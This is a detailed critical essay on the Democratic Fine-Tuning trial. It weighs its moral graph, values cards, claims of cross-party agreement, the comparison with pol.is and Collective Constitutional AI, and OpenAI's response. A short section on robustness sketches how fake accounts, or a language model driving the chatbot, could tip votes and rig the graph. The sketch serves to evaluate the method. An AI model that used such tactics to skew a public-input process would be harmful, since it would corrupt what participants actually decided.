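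The result also fits poorly with the team's own theory. The team rejected a simple vote partly because it held that values depend heavily on context and that people in different situations need different ones. If so, people answering a question about abortion should usually find cards about abortion more useful than cards about a riot. A value specific to one context can still apply to several questions, since someone can be in distress about a pregnancy or about a child. But then the cards should do well where the contexts match and badly where they don't, and an overall average can't show whether that happened.

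To distinguish general values from vague ones, the team could show the cards to readers who had not taken part and ask them to guess which question each card came from. If the readers usually guessed correctly, and participants still chose cards from other questions just as often, the cards would be both specific and useful for other questions. If the readers did no better than chance, vagueness would be the more likely explanation for those choices.

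Klingefjord and colleagues also offer as evidence a conversation about a child who doesn't want to take his Ritalin. One of them played the parent, and GPT-4 had instructions to find suitable cards in the graph and use them to answer. The example shows that a model can apply the cards to a new problem, but a parent's worry about a son who is bored at school is similar to a worry about a son who won't do his homework.

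### How much of the agreement was built in?

The main objection to the claim of agreement is that the team itself removed much of the disagreement. The chatbot replaced slogans and political positions with something more relatable, and the software dropped arrows whose direction people disputed. The remaining results would look harmonious even if the participants were as divided as before.

The team was open about this. Klingefjord and colleagues list four ways in which the process avoids conflict:

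1. A participant's position may not be a value at all, and the value behind it may conflict with nobody's. They consider this the main way.
2. Two values may seem to conflict only because each belongs in a different context.
3. Where a conflict is real, participants may find a third value that balances the two.
4. Where they can't, the team leaves the conflict out of the graph.

Only the last of these has a figure, the 4%. Finding a balancing value resolves a disagreement, but replacing a position with a value may only avoid it. We would need to know how often each happened before we could judge how much of the agreement the participants reached themselves and how much the process produced.

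The Meaning Alignment Institute replies that people's positions obscured their agreement. Its example is the World Values Survey, in which people around the world say whether they agree with statements such as one that we depend too much on science and not enough on faith. People split, but the survey doesn't cover what ways of living faith or science protects for them. The institute suspects that their reasons would overlap much more than their answers do.

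Klingefjord and colleagues add that people can share an ideology without sharing values. Someone may oppose hierarchies because they want to hear from people with little power, or because they think large hierarchies are inefficient. Others may adopt the same opinion because of peer pressure, or because they enjoy sharing a cause. A survey would group them all together, although they care about different things and some may have more in common with their opponents than with one another. On this view, the chatbot helps by separating people's values from their ideology.

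That is a good reply for many disagreements. For example, a couple who can't agree on where to spend a holiday may both say, when asked what makes one good, that they want rest and long dinners, and then notice a third place that offers both. But they may also still disagree about where to go, perhaps because they disagree about what the places are like.

Abortion is often a disagreement of that sort. The "Religious Adherence" participant wrote in her first message that the baby "feels pain and has a soul". This is a belief about what a fetus is, not a slogan or a claim on behalf of her group, and if true, it changes what a wise adviser should say. Two people can both want to protect the vulnerable and give the girl good advice, yet draw opposite conclusions because only one of them thinks the fetus has a soul. If a process keeps their shared values but drops that belief, its results don't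 show whether they can agree on an answer.

The appeal to context has similar limits. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that a conversation moves from one context to another, so values in different parts of the graph can support each other. A model could comfort the girl while she is panicking and help her weigh her options later. This works if the values apply at different moments, but participants can also disagree about the same moment. When she asks what to do, one may want the model to discourage the abortion and another may want it to leave the choice to her.

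Another of the team's experiments could help measure how much disagreement the interview removed. To compare DFT with pol.is, the team had a separate sample of 300 Americans discuss the abortion question on pol.is. It started the discussion with 25 opinions from DFT participants' first replies to the chatbot, before the interview could change them. Klingefjord and colleagues used the discussion to compare participants' survey answers, but the pol.is votes could also show how far apart the parties were on the original opinions.

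The team could then ask a similar sample to judge the values cards and then ChatGPT's replies based on those cards. Suppose Republicans and Democrats differed by 50 percentage points on the opinions, by five on the cards and by ten on the replies. Through the interview, the team would have found common ground that a model could act on. If the gap on the replies were 45 points instead, the parties would have agreed on the wording of the cards and little else. The institute acknowledged that people who endorsed the cards would not necessarily endorse a model trained on them.

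### Disputes that somebody has to lose

Some political disputes are about power, and reflection can't give both sides what they want. Edelman and Klingefjord wrote in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* that they designed their process to filter out such disputes at several stages. The interview draws out values and sets aside a group's goals. On the next screen, participants judge which values are wise, not which ones serve their own interests. The last screen is based on the assumption that some value balances the others and that people can recognize it. They considered this filtering acceptable if most problems have a solution that benefits everyone.

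The trial can't show whether most problems do, since the filters operate before the votes. It also didn't include a clear dispute about power, because all three questions are about how to advise or inform one person. A harder question would have been whether ChatGPT should write campaign material for a ban on abortion, because a victory for one side would be a direct loss for the other.

If such a dispute got past the filters, Edelman and Klingefjord expected it to show up as a cycle. The organizers would then remove the cycle and leave the dispute to another method. Edelman and Klingefjord especially wanted to prevent a large group from using the process against a minority.

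This warning system works if each person's answer is a separate arrow, as in the August plan, but it can fail if the software draws one arrow for each majority, as in the 2024 paper. Suppose 60 participants belong to one group and 40 to another, and all of them judge their own group's value to be wiser than the other's. With separate arrows, 60 point one way and 40 the other, so the conflict is obvious. Under majority rule, the graph has a single arrow toward the larger group's value and no cycle, so it shows a gain in wisdom even though 40 participants disagreed.

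The October rule would catch this case because it drops an arrow when a substantial minority thinks the arrow should point the other way. The rule protects minorities better than a search for cycles does, though it wouldn't help a group too small to count as substantial. The two arrows the institute dropped in October may have been real conflicts of this type, but its report does not list the values involved.

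The process can detect a conflict, but Klingefjord and colleagues admit that it can't resolve cycles. They suggest either building separate, personalized models or settling the matter by another method, such as a vote. Personalized models would undercut the project's aim of producing one model that works for both Republicans and Democrats. A vote would bring back the winners and losers that the team wanted to avoid, but the public would make the decision. For the roughly 4% of conflicts that they left out, the graph contains no recommendation for either value, and the model can use its discretion. That discretion comes from the model's earlier training, so the developer's choices would have the most influence on the questions where the public couldn't agree.

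## Was the process democratic by the grant's own standard?

OpenAI's call defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision by a transparent procedure. DFT came fairly close to meeting this standard. Its sample was broadly representative of one country, most participants liked the experience, and outsiders can inspect the results. But participants never talked to one another, and nobody asked them to approve the finished graph.

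### What participants thought of it

The team surveyed participants after the session. Answers ran from 1 to 5, and Klingefjord and colleagues counted a 4 or 5 as agreement. The table combines the published percentages with the party differences that the Meaning Alignment Institute described in October 2023. Only the first question in the table uses the team's exact words.

| Question | Result | Party difference |
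|---|---|---|
| "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" | 89.1% felt well represented | Republicans agreed more strongly |
| Did the process clarify what is important to you? | 71% | stronger among Republicans |
| Did you learn something about other people's values? | 70.3% | – |
| Did you gain respect for other participants when you saw their values? | 75.2% | stronger among Democrats |
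| Would you trust the process to create a wise version of ChatGPT? | both parties said yes | stronger among Republicans |
| Will your own contribution help shape that version? | both parties said probably | – |
| Is your value in a fair position in the graph? | 89% | – |

Republicans were, if anything, happier with the chatbot than Democrats were, even though its repeated questions about what lies beneath a religious or political conviction could easily annoy conservatives. This counts against the suspicion that the process felt hostile to them, though it doesn't show that their cards were accurate.

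In two summaries, the team claimed more than its questions covered. The institute wrote that 75% of participants gained respect for people "across the political divide", but the question was about other participants in general. A values card doesn't show its author's party, so a Democrat who admired a card about wise mentors may have been admiring another Democrat's card. The abstract of the 2024 paper reports that 89% thought the final moral graph was fair, but the question covered only each participant's own value and its two neighbors, out of 85 values.

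The institute was proudest of the answers about people's own contributions. It argued that voting would fail this test, because people don't think their votes matter. But a vote in a group of 500 counts for far more than a vote in a national election, so the size of the group may explain the result as well as the method does. Participants also had to guess what effect their contributions would have, since no wiser ChatGPT had yet been built from them. The institute admitted that people had judged only the process throughout the survey, and that satisfaction would probably fall once moral graphs had consequences that some of them disliked.

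### Anthropic's public constitution

Paid participants may also give a study high scores out of politeness. The team therefore needed to compare its method with another, and chose Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project announced in October 2023.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region, to help write rules for a chatbot. On a modified version of pol.is, participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, and participants could add their own after 30 votes. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and requests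 that a written principle can't fulfill, such as keeping the model up to date with the news.

To pick the winning statements, the researchers grouped participants by how they had voted, which produced two groups. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. A statement that 90% of one group and 85% of the other accept scores 0.77, while one that 99% of the first group but only 60% of the second accept scores 0.59. The effective cutoff was 0.723, so only the first statement would get in, although a large majority might support both.

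Huang and colleagues set the cutoff so that the public constitution contained 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own. They trained one model on each constitution. The one trained on the public constitution showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did about as well on tests of language, math, helpfulness and harmlessness. They had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution, but they had used public input to train a working model.

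### DFT against pol.is

Klingefjord and colleagues ran two pol.is discussions, each with 300 people from a sample equivalent to DFT's. The first reused Anthropic's opening line, "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The second was the abortion discussion mentioned earlier, which began with DFT participants' first replies.

The second run was a good idea. With only the first run, DFT might have looked better just because a girl's dilemma is more absorbing than a request for rules. Using the abortion question in both methods removes that explanation, at least for the DFT participants who chose that question.

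The first run followed Anthropic's question more closely than its procedure. Klingefjord and colleagues say they used Anthropic's first 25 seed comments, but Huang and colleagues count only 21, so the other four presumably came from Anthropic's participants. In describing the run, Klingefjord's team doesn't mention screening for familiarity with AI or the 30-vote rule, which Anthropic's researchers had added to reduce duplicates and nonsense. Without that rule, a pol.is discussion could be messier, which would probably lower its marks.

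According to Klingefjord and colleagues, DFT scored higher on every relevant question:

- On whether their values expressed what they care about, DFT participants were more likely to feel that they did. The team treats this as input legitimacy.
- On trust, they had more confidence in the process. The team counts this as input legitimacy too.
- On whether their contributions would end up in the right place in the result, they were more optimistic. The team treats this as output legitimacy.

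With samples of 500 and 300 people, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about six percentage points on a question that 80% agree with. Larger gaps would be real differences in how people felt, but their cause would still be hard to determine.

One likely cause of DFT's high ratings is the attention participants received. For much of a 15-minute session, its chatbot asked them about their lives, thanked them for their answers and wrote up what they cared about, whereas on pol.is they clicked through other people's sentences. Most people enjoy being listened to, so participants might have rated a chatbot that collected ordinary rules just as highly.

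The survey questions also suited DFT better. Every DFT participant who finished the interview had approved a card, so what they submitted naturally expressed what they cared about. A pol.is participant may submit nothing and spend the session rejecting statements. That person can do exactly what the organizers need and still give the first question a low score.

The team also designed DFT, ran both methods and chose the questions. There is no sign that it biased the results on purpose, but a group that has spent years on one method will usually run it with more care than a rival's. An independent group could resolve much of this doubt by randomly assigning people to three versions: pol.is, DFT, and a chatbot interview of the same length that ends with a rule instead of a values card. If the third version did as well as DFT, DFT's results would be due to the interview and not to values cards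 or the moral graph.

None of these participants judged a trained model, either. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that full output legitimacy depends on what the public thinks of a model's behavior and its effects on society. They also didn't ask participants whether the right people took part, although that question is on Edelman's own draft list for evaluating democratic processes.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) compares several ways of using AI agents to write policy, including one in which an agent speaks for the participant. Its survey separates enjoyment from fairness. It asks people whether each process was pleasant and whether they would recommend it to a friend, then whether it was consistent, unbiased, ethical and based on accurate information. The question about accuracy would have been useful for DFT, but it would not catch every error.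 The woman behind the "Religious Adherence" card approved it after the chatbot wrongly told her that the card would guide only her own conversations. She had no way of knowing about the mistake and might have rated the process as fully accurate, so only someone who reads the transcripts can catch an error like that.

### Was it deliberation?

DFT met the call's practical requirements. About 500 people took part, which was the minimum. The team released its data, its code and an online explorer for the graph, and OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* also shares the code from all ten teams. The Meaning Alignment Institute published its report on 24 October 2023, four days after the deadline, but the delay hardly matters. A draft of the report, *OpenAI x DFT Early Results*, lists 20 November as the expected date of OpenAI's official publication.

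The sample meets a reasonable reading of "broadly representative", since the call let teams decide whom to include. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes using a lottery with demographic quotas to choose the people who rate a model's answers, but warns that quotas are imperfect stand-ins for values and can miss important viewpoints. DFT is vulnerable to the same problem, for instance with religion.

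Deliberation is harder to judge. The call's definition includes "deliberative discussions", which on a plain reading means people talking to each other. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* calls the procedure a "deliberation process", but participants only read one another's values and voted on them.

The case for DFT starts with the call's footnote, which describes deliberation mostly by its effects, such as a better understanding of one another. DFT seems to have had some of these effects, since 70.3% of participants said they had learned about other people's values. OpenAI also named pol.is and Community Notes among the projects that inspired the program, and people don't hold conversations on either. Huang and colleagues describe tools like pol.is as an attempt to combine fair vote counting with the open-ended exchange of views in deliberation. If OpenAI considers such tools close enough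 to deliberation, it should consider DFT close enough too. Private interviews also have the advantage that a confident speaker can't dominate them.

The case against DFT comes from the same footnote, according to which good deliberation ensures that all sides understand the arguments. DFT removed most of the arguments before anyone else could read them. Someone who saw the "Religious Adherence" card would learn that a participant cared about loyalty to religious principles, but not that she thought the fetus had a soul or why she had stopped being pro-choice. She also never had to answer a person who disagreed with her.

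*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) offers a checklist that makes the comparison more exact:

- How many exchanges were there? She sent ten messages to the chatbot and none to another participant.
- Did people justify their claims? The chatbot asked for their reasons, but other participants saw mainly the finished cards and GPT-4's stories.
- Did positions change, individually and collectively? The team didn't report asking people their original question again at the end, so nobody can tell.
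- Was there room for both individual and collective deliberation? There was plenty for the individual kind and very little for the collective kind.

DFT is better described as guided reflection followed by reading and voting than as discussion, though it achieves some of what OpenAI wanted from deliberation. Adding a discussion would have been fairly easy. According to the text accompanying the checklist, organizers can combine methods, for example by having people deliberate, vote and deliberate again. Since participants disputed the direction of only a few arrows, small groups could have discussed just those. Another of OpenAI's ten teams was already running small-group video calls with an AI facilitator.

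#### Who decided the outcome?

The call also required participants to "decide on an outcome" by a transparent procedure. Anyone can trace a winning value back to the people who supplied it, and the code is public. The two written accounts differ on when an arrow counts, so readers have to check the code for the exact rule.

Participants made the individual judgments but never approved the result, which is odd given the team's own theory. Klingefjord and colleagues compare their method to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, where a large group works on something together and "ultimately approves of it". The team could have shown everyone the winning values for their question and asked for a yes or no. This would have added perhaps a minute to the session, and a yes from a majority of each party would have been much stronger evidence of consent than participants'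 satisfaction with their own cards.

### The review factors

OpenAI used its eight review factors to choose applicants. Finished projects did not have to meet them, but they are still a fair guide to what the company wanted. DFT did well on the first factor, evaluation, because the exit survey and the pol.is runs provided data to compare. It did not report changes in polarization, which OpenAI had suggested as a measure.

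DFT may also have included people whom Anthropic left out. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter produced poor data. Klingefjord and colleagues describe no such filter. OpenAI wanted processes that included people with little knowledge of AI, and a chatbot that explains itself as it goes is a sensible way to do that.

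#### Minority opinions

DFT is good at giving minority views a hearing. One person can add a value to the graph without any votes, whereas a pol.is statement disappears from the final list unless many people agree with it. A value that only one participant holds can even win if others come to think it wiser than their own.

DFT does less for a group that remains unpersuaded. Suppose a population is split 80% to 20% between two groups, and a proposal is accepted by 90% of the larger group but only 20% of the smaller. Overall, 76% are in favor, so an arrow with that support would pass the majority rule in the 2024 paper. Anthropic's formula gives 0.18, far below its cutoff. DFT's stricter October rule might also reject the arrow.

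*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes Collective Constitutional AI as a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern. The multiplication softens majority rule considerably, but only for groups that the software detects. With everyone sorted into two large groups, a small religious minority would probably not be counted separately. Edelman poses a better question in his draft, which is whether the process disregards views that are very important to the minority that holds them. Neither method can answer it, because neither an arrow nor an "agree" vote records how much the issue matters to the person.

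#### Trolls and fake accounts

Klingefjord and colleagues tested robustness against sincere people with strong ideological views, not trolls or fake accounts. They write that malicious participants would require "other measures" and leave hacking and sophisticated attackers for later work. DFT therefore has no evidence on robustness as OpenAI defined it. Prolific's paid participants had little reason to sabotage the trial, but an open website would attract people who did.

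The graph looks easy to attack at the size of the trial. If ten honest people judged a story and seven thought its narrator became wiser, four fake accounts answering no would leave seven out of 14 in favor, which is not a majority, and the arrow would disappear. Attackers could also influence which stories they saw just by giving the chatbot a value on the right theme, because the software picked stories close to each participant's own value. A language model could hold the conversation with the chatbot for them.

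Pol.is has its own weaknesses, but each statement there can collect hundreds of votes. DFT would need many more judgments per arrow, checks on identity, and preferably a trial in which the organizers pay a few dozen people to try to rig the result.

#### Scale

DFT worked online, as OpenAI wanted. Each participant needed about 15 minutes and, on average, about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), or 17.5 million tokens for 500 people. Pol.is needs no tokens. For a million participants, DFT would need 35 billion tokens and 250,000 hours of people's time. Computing gets cheaper, so the time required will probably limit DFT for longer than the tokens will.

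Adding questions raises the cost. The institute estimated that a global run with 100 questions would need $50,000 for recruitment and computing. The trial had about 167 people per question. At that rate, 100 questions would require about 16,700 people, leaving about $3 per person to cover both expenses. The institute would have had to pay participants very little or collect fewer judgments per question, and the first graph was already sparse.

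#### Legibility

DFT participants reported trust, but OpenAI also counted understanding as part of legibility. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than the choices of paid raters, because people can read its principles. DFT's cards share this advantage and explain each value in more detail than a typical principle does. However, the method for choosing the winning cards is much harder to follow. Most people can understand that both groups agreed with a sentence, but few could explain why a value with one incoming arrow might outrank a value with three.

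In a draft, Edelman asks whether the process is simple enough for most people to understand well. A quick test would be to show participants a small graph and ask which value ChatGPT should use, and why. If most of them answered incorrectly, their trust would come from a pleasant experience rather than from understanding how the organizers used their answers.

### What the call left out

OpenAI's definition covers the process only up to the participants' decision. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that methods can be "democratic in name only", depending on how they turn people's input into rules for a model. It cites Schuster and Kilov's argument that all current proposals fail in this way, but argues that techniques such as RLHF and Constitutional AI can serve either experts or the public. The same is true of a moral graph, since the software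 would work just as well if a company filled the graph with its own employees' values.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore looks at who takes part at each stage, which design decisions are open to them, and how their input affects the outcome. DFT's participants could pick one of three questions the team had chosen and edit their cards, but they could not change the definition of a value. Their influence on ChatGPT was up to OpenAI, whose grant call had said the results would not be binding. A survey of the field, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), concludes that companies have explored democratic control of alignment but don't seem to have meaningfully adopted it.

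*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) adds that citizens can also object to what a government is already doing and withdraw their consent, and that users of a deployed AI system need a similar power. The institute had planned to give users part of this power. When a fine-tuned model handled a case badly, they would name the values they wished it had used, and their answers would update the graph and lead to a new model. Users could add to the graph this way, but the plan did not mention letting them remove anything. If the "Religious Adherence" participant had found a model using her card to encourage a Muslim in his faith, she would have needed a way to withdraw the card.

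## How did OpenAI respond to the results?

OpenAI shared the team's code, linked to its report, and briefly described its chatbot in a recap of the program. In the lessons it drew there, OpenAI did not mention the moral graph or the claim that Republicans and Democrats had come to agree. Some of its staff were more interested than this suggests, and one of its researchers co-wrote the team's 2024 paper.

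### Questions at the Demo Day

OpenAI staff and outside researchers questioned the team at the Demo Day in September 2023, when the team had little data to show. On 20 September, the Meaning Alignment Institute was still inviting newsletter readers to join its "OpenAI-backed experiment to democratically fine-tune ChatGPT's values".

In *Democratic Input to AI Demo Day* (2023), an attendee wrote down four questions put to the team. One was whether the moral graph could contain cycles, and the team said it could. Another was how the team would deal with biased opinions, but the attendee noted no answer. A third was about representative stakeholders, which the team treated as a job for other grantees. The last was how the team could tell whether the chatbot conversations were going well.

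In OpenAI's transcript, an online viewer asked how the team knew that the process worked across cultures. The speaker replied that it was "very early". The team was watching how people talked with the chatbot, which he thought was the hardest part, and how much they agreed about the stories. The team also read people's typed reasons for thinking that the person in a story had become wiser, to check that they weren't clicking at random. So far, he said, people from a wide range of backgrounds could describe their values and assess the stories.

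That answer was about whether people could complete the process. The viewer's question also covered whether it recorded different cultures' values equally well, which a trial with only American participants could not show. The reasons participants typed could have been some of the team's best evidence of whether they were judging the values or just enjoying a well-told story, but the team did not analyze them in its October report or in the main text of its 2024 paper.

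Before the next presentation, someone, apparently the OpenAI host, said that talking to the chatbot about their own life had felt "very natural." This was a friendly comment on the interface, made before the team had its main results.

### From October to January

The team published its report in its own newsletter on 24 October 2023. In a draft, the team had written that OpenAI would officially publish the report on 20 November. OpenAI posted a recording of the September Demo Day presentations on 29 November, but it did not include the October findings. OpenAI published its recap of the program on 16 January 2024, eight weeks after the date in the draft.

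OpenAI did not explain the timing in the recap. The November date comes from the team's draft, so it may have been provisional.

OpenAI also did not publish its own edition of the report. Its public code repository links to the team's newsletter for the findings. The repository entry mentions the moral graph, which the lessons in the recap do not, but it gives no results from the trial.

### One mention among the lessons

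OpenAI grouped its lessons under five headings and mentioned DFT under the first, "Public opinion can change frequently". It cited the DFT team's chatbot as an example of how the teams captured people's views, and wrote that the chatbot presented scenarios and produced cards for participants to review and evaluate. The DFT trial could not have shown that views change often, because each participant went through a single session.

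Many teams had found that opinions shifted, sometimes from one day to the next, so OpenAI wanted a process that could capture "hard-to-change and perhaps more fundamental values" and still detect real changes of view. This aim suits DFT well, since the Meaning Alignment Institute had hoped that its values would matter to people "in a timeless way". Values cards that stay the same while opinions shift would be a strong reason to prefer DFT to a poll. The institute could have tested this by interviewing some participants again a month later, without showing them their first card.

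#### The passage on polarized groups

More surprisingly, OpenAI did not cite the team under the heading "Finding agreement within polarized groups", even though agreement between Republicans and Democrats was the first result in the summary of the team's October report. OpenAI instead cited the teams Collective Dialogues, Energize.AI and Recursive Public. It reported that all the guidelines Collective Dialogues produced with US participants had over 72% support among Democrats, independents and Republicans, even on vaccine information.

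OpenAI gave no reason for leaving DFT out. It might have done so because the passage is about policy proposals, and the DFT team had told the Demo Day audience that it was producing a fine-tuned model, not a policy. Another possible reason is that the Collective Dialogues team could give a simple figure for support in each party, while the DFT team had published no such figure and its claim takes longer to explain.

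OpenAI's staff may also have doubted the claim, though nothing in the recap indicates that they did. The single mention of DFT is not a sign of disfavor either, because OpenAI named six teams, including DFT, in only one bullet point each of the lessons. For several of the others, it also described a method without giving a finding. Collective Dialogues was the exception, appearing in five bullet points.

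Another phrase in the recap may refer to DFT. OpenAI's list of what the projects covered includes ways to "map beliefs to dimensions that can be used to fine-tune model behavior". The mention of fine-tuning suggests DFT, but the case law team used the term "dimensions", so OpenAI could have meant either project.

The recap is therefore poor evidence of what OpenAI thought of DFT's results. OpenAI considered the chatbot worth describing, but the recap doesn't show that anyone there had checked the claim about the two parties, so citing it as confirmation would be a mistake.

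#### What other teams had learned

OpenAI also reported that some teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism went along with more support for how AI models behave. DFT recruited its participants online too, and one of them wrote, "I'm happy to help improve ChatGPT." Some of the trust participants expressed in DFT's survey may have come from liking AI in general. That would not explain why they rated DFT above pol.is, though, because the team used equivalent samples for both.

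OpenAI also reported that some participants in the program were nervous about using AI to write policy and wanted to know when and how organizers used it. The Collective Dialogues team found that people still considered its process trustworthy and legitimate when it combined AI with other steps, such as having experts edit the AI's text or holding a final vote. DFT relied heavily on GPT-4 and had no final vote. Its participants still trusted it, but the team's finding is another reason to add a vote.

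### What individual staff did

Ryan Lowe, an OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, was the most closely involved. OpenAI thanked him in its May 2023 call for applications and again in the January recap. In between, he gave the team input on *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* and detailed feedback on drafts of its October report. He then wrote the 2024 paper with Klingefjord and Edelman. The paper lists their affiliation as the Meaning Alignment Institute, but Klingefjord and colleagues explain in a footnote that most of the work dates from when Lowe was a researcher at OpenAI.

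Lowe also gave the team money. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord asked for donations toward the project's next stage and listed Lowe as an adviser. The appeal raised $5,550, of which Lowe gave $5,000 and Ivan Vendrov, a member of the DFT team, gave $500. Lowe commented that he had spent many months thinking about how to align AI with human values and looking for the best teams working on it, and that the work of Edelman, Klingefjord and their team was "at the top of the list".

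Lowe did not connect this search to the grant program. OpenAI thanked him in both posts without saying what for, and there is no evidence that he helped choose DFT.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people, gave feedback on drafts of the team's October report. Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee, who organized OpenAI's grant program and wrote the January recap, gave feedback on the team's 2024 paper before it came out.

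So DFT attracted people who worked on how OpenAI trains its models, as well as those who ran the grants. This is encouraging because someone who had helped develop RLHF would know whether a moral graph could realistically serve as a training target. Commenting on a draft doesn't imply agreement with it, though Lowe clearly thought highly of the work. His support did not commit OpenAI to anything, and Klingefjord and colleagues do not say whether the company assigned him to the paper or he worked on it out of his own interest.

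#### How independent was the 2024 paper?

The paper was not independent of OpenAI. OpenAI's nonprofit funded the trial, an OpenAI researcher co-wrote the paper, and the program's organizers commented on it. The paper also reports that DFT outperformed a method that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had helped develop. Klingefjord and colleagues disclosed their ties to OpenAI in a footnote and the acknowledgments.

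They don't seem to have written to please the company. They criticize RLHF, which OpenAI relied on and Lowe had worked on. They also argue against training models simply to obey their operators, which is an awkward message for a company that sells access to its models.

A more serious concern is that all three authors had a stake in the method. Lowe had advised the team before the trial and later helped fund its next step, so his co-authorship should not count as an outside expert's endorsement. The paper also contains no evaluation of DFT by OpenAI, though readers who see an OpenAI researcher among the authors might think the company had evaluated and approved it. An independent check would require someone who had no part in designing DFT to repeat the trial.

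### A new team and two promises

OpenAI closed its January recap by announcing that it was forming a "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers. It gave the team two tasks:

- to build a system that collects public input on model behavior and encodes it into OpenAI's systems
- to keep working with outside advisers and the grant teams, including on pilots that would use the grant prototypes in steering OpenAI's models

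These plans went further than the non-binding experiments of the original call. OpenAI now said that it was designing a complete process for gathering outside input and using it "to train and shape the behavior of our models". It was also hiring engineers to do the work, a stronger commitment than expressing a hope. The promise of pilots mattered especially for DFT because a pilot could have supplied the training step that its trial lacked.

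OpenAI's promises were still vague. The company did not name the prototypes it would use or say how much weight the public's input would have if its own staff disagreed. Its only indication of timing was that it looked forward to combining its research with the teams' ideas "in the coming months". It could keep both promises without ever using a moral graph. Outsiders could have held OpenAI to its commitments much more easily if it had named a prototype and a date, and agreed to publish the pilot's results even if they were bad.

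#### The team's account in April 2024

The team existed by April 2024, and Lee described its work in a talk for the OpenAI Forum, the company's online community. OpenAI listed two grantees as guest speakers, Kevin Feng from the case-law project and Andrew Konya from Collective Dialogues, but nobody from DFT.

Lee included DFT among his examples and explained the moral graph, which the January lessons had left out. He did not mention agreement between the parties, but when he described Collective Dialogues, he emphasized that it measured different groups' support for each part of a policy.

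One listener asked how the moral graph compared with the values already present in a language model. Lee replied that measuring those values first would be a good baseline, and that the DFT team could then fine-tune a model on the graph and see what had changed. This would be a sensible experiment because GPT-4 had helped write both the cards and the stories, so the graph might largely contain values that the model already had, in which case training on it would change little. But Lee made clear that he was only suggesting ideas, saying that this "isn't work that I'm currently actively involved in" and that the DFT team could speak to it better.

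According to OpenAI's transcript of the talk, the process Lee's own team was developing looked more like the case-law project. Experts would review sample cases on a topic such as mental health and decide which features mattered for the chatbot's response. Members of the public would then review the cases, propose the outcomes and values they wanted, and vote on one another's proposals. Finally, the experts would use the ranked results to write specific instructions for the model's behavior.

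Lee wanted to keep experts from setting the goals. For example, experts might want a chatbot to help people as much as possible because there are too few therapists, while the public might prefer that people rely on chatbots less. DFT also asks the public what a model should value, but it has the model apply the answers instead of experts. Lee added that his team was incorporating "a number of the grant prototypes" into OpenAI's development and deployment processes, but he did not say which ones.

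## Was any model trained on the moral graph?

There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a model on the moral graph that the 500 participants built. The Meaning Alignment Institute released a model in 2024, but it learned from values that a language model generated. OpenAI later collected public input by other methods, and its accounts of that work from 2025 and 2026 do not mention DFT.

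### The plan for training

In October 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute still planned to fine-tune a version of ChatGPT on the graph, using it the way Constitutional AI uses a list of principles. A model would judge possible answers by whether they expressed "a wise value, and one taken from relevant contexts in the moral graph".

For the girl who asks about abortion, the judging model would identify which contexts apply, such as advising someone in distress, and look up the winning values for those contexts, which the team chose with PageRank. It would then compare each answer with the criteria on those values' cards. If one criterion was about finding people with more life experience, an answer suggesting that she talk to an aunt she trusts would score better than a list of opinions.

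The institute considered two ways to use such judgments in training. It could use the graph to generate good answers for a model to imitate, or train a reward model, as in RLHF. Human reviewers could apply the same criteria, so the institute could have checked the judging model against people before training anything.

The obstacle was the size of the graph, which covered only three questions. OpenAI's researchers used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model for InstructGPT. A context such as distress applies to many prompts beyond those three questions. But a manager's question about how to fire a friend may not fit any context in the graph, and a poor match would reward the wrong value. This is a good reason for the $50,000 global run of 100 questions that the institute wanted.

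#### What the 2024 paper did instead

In their paper, Klingefjord and colleagues reported no model trained on the moral graph. They divided the task of aligning a model with human values into collecting values, reconciling them and training the model, and left the training "for future work". Elsewhere they wrote that they used PageRank to get winning values "in order to fine-tune a model", which could easily be read as saying that they had fine-tuned one.

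In the conversation about the boy who doesn't want his Ritalin, GPT-4 wrote a short phrase describing the context at each turn, matched it to the contexts on the graph's arrows and retrieved a winning card. It then reasoned about which of the card's criteria applied and wrote a reply. This method changes GPT-4's input but not its weights.

Prompting costs little, anyone can see which card the model retrieved, and changes to the graph take effect immediately. But whoever runs the model can delete the instructions in a minute, so prompting is poorly suited to the team's goal of a model that would sometimes resist its operators.

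For comparison, Klingefjord and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 2.1 answer similar messages from a parent while choosing the most relevant principle from a constitution. It chose a principle about not appearing to have medical authority, and its replies repeatedly included a statement that it couldn't give medical advice. This shows how a general principle can produce an unhelpful reply, but the better reply can't be attributed to the moral graph because the two conversations used different models as well as different guidance. A fair test would run the same model with each set of guidance, use questions from people outside the team, and hide from the judges which guidance produced which answer.

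### Paying for a model

Klingefjord raised $5,550 on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, to train an open model. He wrote that another source had already committed the final $25,000. The money would pay for computing, crowd workers to evaluate the model, and the salaries of two full-time staff and a part-time engineer. He expected the project to take four to six months and to produce a model, a dataset and an academic paper.

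The appeal proposed generating synthetic data using the team's theory of moral learning, rather than interviewing more people, and then fine-tuning a model on that data. Klingefjord said the project could fail if a moral graph had to be bigger than the team expected before it improved much on existing methods.

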